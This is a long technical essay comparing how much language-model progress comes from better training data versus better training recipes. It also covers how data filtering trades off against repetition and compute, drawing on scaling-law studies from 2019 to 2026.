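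Patel and Han used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so they searched for the best balance for each combination. They compared the finished models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss because each dataset has its own held-out text and some text is easier to predict.

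At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave one of 3.7. These are equivalent to annual multipliers of about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

The figure for data reflects which pages the datasets contain much more than how many pages they contain. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, this means roughly 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText holds. The newer datasets are far larger, but the extra text was of little use for training models this small.

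Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations once each at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This grid includes the measurement missing from the steel plant, the score of a new recipe on new data. They then fitted a simple formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

The formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% comes from noise and from interactions, where a recipe does unusually well or badly on a particular dataset. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

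Patel and Han measured a joint gain in compute efficiency of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year gives 11 to 20 times, which is far below the product of the separate gains from recipe and data. If those gains were independent, they would multiply, and the newest recipe on the newest data would need about 44 times less compute (12.0 × 3.7) than the 2019 pair.

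Both results can be true, because gains in score can add without the multipliers multiplying. The multipliers would multiply only if each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points at every budget. Very small models tend to score close to chance whatever they train on, so the curves may flatten at small budgets. For a multiplier of 44, the 2025 pair would have to match the 2019 pair's best score with 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the smallest budget in the experiment. The formula could also fit most of the grid well but overestimate the score for the newest recipe and data together.

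Because of the shortfall, how much credit data and the recipe each get depends on which changes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, new data alone gives a factor of 12.0, and a new recipe then adds a factor of only about 1.25. In the other order, the recipe gives 3.7 and the data then adds about 4. Averaging the two orders, as a Shapley value does, gives about 7 for data and 2.1 for the recipe. Data's gain is still larger by the same ratio as before, but for a team that already has a modern recipe, better data gives a factor of about 4.

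### What small models leave out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that recipe research mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible at all. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. Changes that prevent these failures may save almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old recipes mostly work. (Even there, their version of GPT-3's recipe had some unstable runs on the Pile.)

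They also suspect that small models benefit more from clean data, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large model may be able to learn from good and bad pages together. Developers of leading models also train them on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A strict filter would then leave too little text, and the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times.

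The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText at larger budgets. The datasets might also have ranked differently on a test of programming or law. Ultra-FineWeb's developers chose their trusted texts by checking whether they raised a model's benchmark scores, so some of the twelvefold gain may come from a closer match to this kind of test.

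The recipe figures are less certain than their error bars suggest, because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, which Patel and Han only partly tuned. GPT-NeoX's recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest. Patel and Han also did not test machine-written data, text from paid experts or reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks.

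### Progress mistaken for better algorithms

A year earlier, in August 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment, training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year to see where the gains come from. Millidge expected the data to matter more, arguing that better data accounts for most of what forecasters usually call "algorithmic progress", meaning all AI progress that doesn't come from compute.

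Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model with almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but much better results. Its developers used more data, and more of it resembled the tasks used to test models. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also pointed to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies that each had about $1 billion in revenue, much of it apparently from AI laboratories.

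The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, because training on more text also takes more compute. Millidge called the argument "theoretically just vibes" and thought new algorithms had begun to contribute more again, especially in reinforcement learning. Data quality also depends on what the model is for. Millidge guessed that Llama 2 is still better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, Qwen3's data is better for the tasks people care about, and a benchmark of old forum posts would show no progress.

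Anson Ho, in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, finds the argument partly convincing. Ho's best guess is that better data and recipes together cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, though anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The two models' architectures don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, so much of it must come from other changes.

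One possible explanation for language models' fast progress is training data written by other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data can explain all of it. The other possible explanation is improvements to the training recipe that save more compute as training scales up. Ho notes that models had kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

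*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, applies the same accounting to one small case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, an open project called nanochat matched its score on DataComp-LM's Core tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Data is the largest factor, but the essay presents the split as a plausible guess chosen to fit the total. Training nanochat on data like GPT-2's would test that guess.

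### Gains measured by loss

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for the recipe in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate, from a study Ho co-wrote, that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a given loss.

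Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted from the separate results, a shortfall much like the one in Patel and Han's figures. The largest reduction came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. This reduction grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

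Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that budget, they attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else they counted, for a total gain of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, they compare the factors' logarithms, and by that measure the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. But the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Ho points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a slightly different slope at small budgets would greatly change the result at large ones.

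The factor of 3.7 for better balance is hard to classify because it counts as a recipe improvement but comes from training smaller models on more text. Early work led by the physicist Jared Kaplan recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that developers should instead increase model size and training text in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Patel and Han balanced size and text for every combination, so their 2019 recipe benefited from a rule that developers did not know at the time. That probably made little difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules give similar results, but a larger experiment run in the same way would leave out a real gain from better recipes.

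None of these experiments changed the data. The total of 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one of several possible causes. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930, leaving a factor of only 3.2. A LessWrong reader pointed out that a naive reading of this gap would limit data's contribution to a factor of about 3 over eleven years, but doubted that interpretation because the experiments measured loss, and better data probably improves task performance more than loss. A member of the team replied that they had never claimed that data must fill the gap. The gap also doubled when the team revised its estimates, so it is a poor guide to the value of data.

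Loss on web text can be a misleading measure of improvements in data. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu answers more science questions correctly than one trained on ordinary FineWeb, but it is worse at predicting most broad web text. Researchers who compared the two datasets by loss on web pages would conclude that FineWeb-Edu was worse.

Gundlach and colleagues use other studies to roughly estimate data's contribution. They report that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another at compute budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though the DataComp-LM team claims a factor of 10 for its dataset. They consider the estimate too uncertain to include in their total, and they cite work by Patel and Han suggesting that newer datasets could matter more.

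Part of the disagreement comes from the periods the two studies cover. The Transformer appeared in 2017, two years before Patel and Han's period begins, so all seven of their recipes already use it. But some conflict remains even without the Transformer. The other recipe gains that Gundlach and colleagues count come to about 10 at 2023 budgets, compared with up to 3 for data, which is the reverse of Patel and Han's ranking.

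### Compute at the frontier

Most of the improvement in the best models came from more compute rather than greater efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance differences among the highest-scoring models.

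They fitted a formula to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score after allowing for guessing. The period term captures improvements shared by all developers, the company term captures a developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5, so a model in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in the first to reach the same score. Over the same time, the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

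On a logarithmic scale, the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency is about 19% of the combined growth from shared efficiency and compute. Data's contribution through shared progress would be no larger than that even if every shared improvement had been in data. Patel and Han's result is compatible with this limit because they compare data with recipes at equal compute, which leaves out the growth of compute.

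But data also affects other parts of the formula. Mertens and colleagues count a company's high-quality datasets as part of its "secret sauce", along with its fine-tuning methods and engineering skill. Microsoft has one of the largest company effects, getting as much from its compute as small developers would from 60.5 times more. It also makes the Phi models, which it trains largely on machine-written text, so the number may partly reflect its data. It may also reflect how closely that data resembles exam questions.

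The compute term also includes data, because Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the tokens while keeping the model the same size counts purely as more compute, even though the developer had to find the extra tokens. So the 80% to 90% is evidence that scale matters, and scale includes the amount of text.

The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no figures for the compute this takes. It also relies on outside estimates of the compute for models such as GPT-4.5. Efficiency mattered more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell about fiftyfold.

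### The laboratories' loss curves

In late 2026 two leading laboratories published records that might have settled how much of frontier models' progress came from data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's pretraining results since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity is another name for the average loss, −log p, on the next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

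METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The curve can't show how much of this improvement came from data, because OpenAI changed its data, recipe and compute from one model to the next and the chart gives only their combined effect. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least let readers estimate a multiplier for data and recipe together. The loss also depends on the choice of test text. A model that trains on more code will usually predict code better, so a change in the training mixture could lower this loss without any change in the recipe.

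The acceleration also has several possible causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a series of larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between models, which can alter the scores. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

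Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who worked on the early scaling rule, is now the company's chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but its curve has the same limitation, because it follows finished models, each with its own mixture of changes. Kaplan adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The curve therefore leaves out a large part of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

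To separate the effect of data from that of the training recipe, a laboratory would have to train four models with equal compute, one for each combination of old or new data and old or new recipe, and test them on the same tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic could both do this, but neither curve includes such a comparison.

### Metric, scale and period

The estimates differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

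| Source | Period | Measure | Scale | Factor from data | Factor from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019–2026 | Core tests | GPT-2's level | 8 (a guess) | 5 (a guess) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 3 (from other studies) | 3,360 |
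| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | All sizes, up to the frontier | Not separated | 7.5 (includes shared data gains) |

The measured rate of progress can depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it makes no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it always stays twice as efficient as they are. The later starting point is more useful for someone deciding what to work on now, because the gain from switching to the Transformer can't be repeated.

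From that starting point, the evidence favours data for small models that answer general questions. Data's 3.2 to 1 lead in Patel and Han is large enough to hold even with a fair amount of error in the recipe figures, and it agrees with what DataComp-LM found about filtering. It is much weaker evidence about loss, or about tasks such as programming that the ten benchmarks don't cover.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest models. GPT-4.5 took about 400 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, by the estimate that Mertens and colleagues use. Some recipe improvements save more as compute grows, and strict filtering may help less, so data's lead could shrink or reverse at that scale. But the laboratories also buy expert answers and generate text for particular tasks, and Patel and Han's experiment measured neither.

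## Why filtering can matter less as compute grows

A filter raises the average quality of the training text but leaves less of it. The finished DCLM dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 240 trillion. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so its developers would have to train on the dataset about five times. This shortage is growing because, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Developers with compute to spare can repeat the best pages or add worse ones, and the better choice depends on how much compute they have.

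### What a repeated page is worth

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss. The most common form comes from the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla scaling:

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses. The first term is the loss from the model being too small, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from having too little text. If β is 0.3, doubling the text cuts this term by 19%. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict every next word.

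The formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, adapted it for repeated text after training more than 400 models on parts of C4, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They replaced D with the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 is their estimate from the experiments. The formula gives these values:

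| Epochs | Value, in fresh tokens per token of text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens for one epoch. After about 16 epochs, further repeats add little.

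Under the formula, text repeated endlessly is worth at most 16 times its size in fresh tokens. If a filter keeps a tenth of a pool, the kept text is therefore worth at most 1.6 times the pool's size, while the whole pool can be worth up to 16 times its size. With unlimited compute, filtering would then help only if a kept page were worth about ten average pages. This argument is rough because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to text of similar quality throughout.

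The formula also wrongly implies that more epochs never do harm. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens and found that its loss on new text eventually rose. The model had begun to overfit, learning details of its training text that did not carry over. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

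They also tested two filters on models with 4.2 billion parameters. One kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia found easiest to predict, and it improved benchmark scores even though training had to go through that text almost twice. The other removed duplicates and did not help. Because C4 is already fairly clean, they also tried a noisier dataset, where filtering was more effective. They advise developers to reserve filters for noisy data and otherwise to repeat text or add computer code.

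### The best filter depends on the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed the trade-off with images in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They trained CLIP models for different lengths of time, some on a full pool of 128 million captioned images from the DataComp contest and others on the roughly 10% of it kept by a filter like the one used for the LAION dataset.

DataComp's rules set the length of training at 128 million images, counting repeats. At that length, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million images, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. By then, the model using the filtered set had trained on each image about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the model using the full pool. The ranking of datasets in DataComp therefore depends partly on how much training the organisers chose to allow.

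Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by modeling each group of images as less useful with every repeat. In their fit, the top 10% of images starts out most useful, but after four epochs, another pass over it teaches the model less than a first pass over images ranked between the top 30% and the top 40%. For ImageNet accuracy, they estimate that keeping the top 10% is best for runs of up to 100 million images, the top 20% for runs of up to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

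The exact crossing points may not hold for larger pools. CLIP learns by comparing images with each other's captions, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues say the crossing points could therefore come much later.

A similar shift occurs with text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ranked web pages with DCLM's quality classifier and mixed the best ones with ordinary web text. They measured loss on the trusted text that had served as the classifier's examples of high quality. The top 5% of pages gave the lowest loss in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% did in longer runs. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens and had to be repeated far more often.

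### When the curves cross

A dataset can lose its advantage at larger scales even when no text is repeated. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from the same Common Crawl text, 14 by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters without showing any model the same text twice, and the datasets' rankings still changed with scale.

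According to Ardalani and colleagues, earlier studies found that a new architecture mostly changes the scaling law's coefficients, A and B. If only B falls, the new architecture needs the same fraction of the old one's data at every scale. Changing the data also shifted the exponents, α and β, so the advantage of one dataset over another could grow, shrink or reverse as scale increases.

For the text at the start of the pipeline, the data term was 1,537/D^0.23. Removing offensive pages, badly formatted pages and exact duplicates changed it to 157/D^0.16. At 10 billion tokens, the filtered text's term is about half as large, but it shrinks more slowly, and the two terms would meet at around 10¹⁴ tokens. The example shows how a crossing can arise, but it doesn't reliably locate one, because rounding in the exponents alone could move that point a long way and the fitted values of E also differ.

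The DataComp-LM team found that datasets ranked in much the same order whether the models trained on them were small or large. But their largest model was only about 17 times the size of their smallest, and that range may be too narrow for most curves to cross. Rankings also depend on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked their 14 filtered datasets by any one of the fitted numbers, the rankings agreed only moderately between test collections.

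They estimate that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 100. The estimate comes from curves extended far past the team's own experiments, and nobody has observed the saving in a training run. The team trained models on at most 40 billion tokens of filtered data, so the largest possible run on that data took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which the team marks on its charts for comparison, took about 20,000 times as much, and the charts continue to 10³⁵ FLOP.

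At that distance, small errors in loss become large errors in compute. In the curve fitted to the deduplicated text, the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.11, so cutting that part of the loss by a tenth takes 2.6 times the compute, and cutting it by 40% takes about a hundred times. The result depends heavily on E, which the fit puts at 0.50 before exact duplicates are removed and 0.05 after. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues report that the usual formula put E below 0.1 for 59% of their pairs of training and test text. They call such values incompatible with theory, and by that standard 0.05 is too low.

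A more stable fitting method produced the same general pattern of shifts in exponents and coefficients. The evidence that rankings depend on scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular saving.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues went further and asked whether developers with enough compute should filter at all. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any amount of compute. They varied model size, training length and weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. The experiments took more than 20,000 hours on high-end chips.

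Text with "no filter" had still gone through extraction, but it contained everything the usual rules remove, including keyword lists, repetitive pages and pages in other languages.

The experiment on the 670-million-token sample compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Three applied a single rule each (for English, repetition or common words), the fourth applied all the RefinedWeb rules, and the fifth used the complete DCLM pipeline. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the first four versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered text for long enough. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

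The DCLM pipeline had left only 14 million tokens of the sample, which might have been too few for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased the DCLM-filtered set to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Large enough models still performed better when trained on the unfiltered text.

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written text. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so the unfiltered training text did not do better because it resembled the test text. But loss may undervalue filters, since the strict filters that Nait Saada and colleagues tested could raise science scores without improving prediction of high-quality text. Mohri and colleagues also ran three simple question-answering benchmarks, which showed roughly the same pattern as loss but with much more noise, so their evidence is stronger for text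 prediction than for task performance.

### One crossing in numbers

For larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared only the unfiltered text and the RefinedWeb rules. They looked for the crossing point, the length of training at which the unfiltered text beats the best result the filtered text reaches at any length. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the crossings come at about these points:

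| Size of sample | Epochs on unfiltered text | Tokens read in training | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.67 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Compute is calculated with the usual estimate of 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the last row, ten epochs of 10 billion tokens make 100 billion tokens, so a model with 10⁹ parameters takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The RefinedWeb rules keep about 13% of the text, or 1.3 billion tokens. A run of the same length would repeat those tokens 77 times, well past the point where repeats stop helping.

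The table also shows that a sample 15 times larger takes 150 times the compute before the unfiltered text overtakes the filtered text. Larger models reach this crossing after fewer epochs, so developers can avoid some of the extra compute by increasing model size along with the data. Small models may never reach it. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text on the smallest sample but not on the 10-billion-token one.

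*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Ten epochs of the finished DCLM dataset, which is roughly the best tenth of the RefinedWeb text, beat one epoch of that text. The result held across several compute budgets, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens.

It depended on increasing weight decay. With the default setting, the large model scored 48.9 on DataComp-LM's Core tests after ten epochs. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3, still below the 55.0 that the same model scored after one epoch on ten times as much DCLM text. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats.

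The two studies are compatible because they gave the larger dataset different amounts of training. Fang and colleagues trained on it for one pass, whereas in the last row of the table the unfiltered text needed ten passes to outperform the filtered text. Fang and colleagues expected their result to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute. Another difference is that they compared a strict filter with a looser one rather than with no filter.

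### Adding junk on purpose

Keyword lists and broken pages do surprisingly little harm. Mohri and colleagues tested the extent of this by adding two kinds of artificial junk to their smallest sample.

One kind consisted of random strings. Mohri and colleagues invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents, which contain nothing to learn about language. Adding these documents to the training text made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The difference shrank as models grew, and a small amount, equal to 20% of the sample, helped slightly. The researchers suggest that the strings may have limited overfitting, or may have resembled real text a little because they had spaces between words of similar length.

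The other kind consisted of new web pages with the words on each page shuffled. The smallest model again did worse. But with 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages overtook those trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when the mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as real text. The loss for that mixture was still falling when the experiment ended. A shuffled page about removing rust from a chisel no longer has any grammar, but a model can still learn from it that "rust" and "chisel" tend to occur together.

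Shuffled text did not help with the first word of a document, where the model cannot yet distinguish a normal page from a shuffled one. After a few words it can, and it then applies what it has learned about normal text.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that random noise raised prediction loss by much less than its share of the data. They warn that the noise may still reduce performance on downstream tasks, which does not depend on loss alone. The same gap between prediction loss and task performance weakens the main result of Mohri and colleagues.

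### Why size helps

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why large networks tolerate junk. It replaces the network with a linear function that can store only r separate patterns, where r is called its rank. The data come from several tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs are different enough to tell apart. Each pattern has a strength σ, which is larger if the pattern is common. The best possible function stores the r strongest patterns, and its error is

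σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

In other words, the error is the total of the patterns it had no room for, plus whatever nobody could predict.

Suppose there is one useful pattern with σ² = 3 and one junk pattern with σ² = 4, which is larger because junk is more common. A rank-1 function learns the junk pattern and gets the useful task wrong. If a filter removes the junk, the same function learns the useful pattern instead. A rank-2 function can learn both patterns, so filtering doesn't help.

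This matches the experiments in which junk hurt the small models and barely affected the large ones. But it assumes unlimited data, so it cannot show how long a real network would have to train. It also explains only why junk stops doing harm, so the benefit of unfiltered text has to come from useful information in the pages that filters discard.

### False statements

Junk such as random strings is harmless in this model because the function can tell it apart from useful text. A false statement in ordinary prose is more like a wrong label. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it is trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough.

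They derive a condition for when a filter helps with such errors. Suppose a large model answers a question by a kind of vote among the relevant statements in its training text, and a share p of them are right. If a filter keeps a share T of the right statements and F of the wrong ones, the share that is right afterwards is

p / (p + (1 − p) × F/T)

If the share of correct statements, p, is 0.6, a filter that keeps half of the correct statements and a tenth of the wrong ones raises p to 0.88. If p is already 0.94, the same filter raises it only to 0.99. A filter that keeps the same share of both leaves p unchanged, and a very strict filter can make things worse if it removes most of the correct pages on a subject.

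To estimate p, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU exam questions and had a language model judge each page. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, which makes p about 0.94. In medical genetics, the ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was 12 to 1, the lowest of the four subjects for which they give figures. They chose subjects with rare keywords so that the search would work, and the ratio may not be as good for health advice or politics. The estimate also doesn't account for documents planted on the web to corrupt a model.

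### The whole of Common Crawl

The samples in these experiments are tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues extended the trend in the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens to beat its RefinedWeb version. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and another assuming four epochs. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOP.

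That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is still ten times too small. They expect filtering to remain important until compute reaches that level.

The two methods give the same compute but imply very different training runs. Four epochs of 240 trillion tokens is about 10¹⁵ tokens, on which 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model a tenth of that size for about 42 epochs. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and the projected compute is more than a billion times that of the crossing worked out above. The trend lines fit the measured points very well, but that is weak evidence for a projection so far beyond them.

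Duplicates are another difficulty. A random sample of one page in 24,000 will rarely contain two copies of the same page, while the full pool contains many copies of many pages. One pass through the full pool therefore repeats a lot of text, so the pool has less new material than the samples suggest. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference but do not expect it to change their general conclusion.

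They also list other things they did not test. They trained only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and mixture-of-experts models may be less stable on messy data. They did no fine-tuning or other training after pretraining, did not change the data during a run, and weighted all pages equally. Their pool also predates 2023, so it contains little machine-written text. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply or a larger replication.

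### The bitter lesson

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri and colleagues, refers in its title to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that methods that build in human knowledge tend to do better at first and then fall behind general methods that make better use of growing compute. On this view, hand-made filters are the latest example, because they encode people's ideas about good writing, which help small models but hinder large ones.

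This objection to data-centric machine learning applies much more to filters than to data. The unfiltered text produced better results because it contained more information, which fits Banko and Brill's older thesis that more data matters more than a better algorithm. Compute alone would not have been enough, since training on the filtered datasets already used as much compute as was helpful. Sutton has also questioned how well the lesson fits language models. Rogers (2026) quotes him in a set of slides as saying that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

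Developers can also choose how many times a model sees each document, not just whether to keep it. They can show it the best documents many times and the worst once. Fang and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter models. When they had far more text than they needed, using one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents worked best. When text was scarcer, it was better to include more documents and give the good ones extra copies.

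Scarce text can be repeated many times in such a mixture. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes over a small target collection, such as German text in a mostly English dataset, reached 15 to 20, because the rest of the mixture supplied new text. Larger models did best with fewer passes. Wang and Kanamori also found that the best number changes with model size in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026). For a 520-million-parameter model on mathematical text, eight passes gave a lower loss than sixteen and took less training.

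Researchers disagree about what else determines the number. Sedova and colleagues report that it depends on the amount of target text, whereas *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found almost no relation between the two. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating part of a dataset can waste compute. Its evidence comes from models of up to 344 million parameters, with repeated text making up a tenth of the training tokens. Mohri and colleagues compared filtering only with treating every page equally, so keeping every page but favouring the best ones might beat both.

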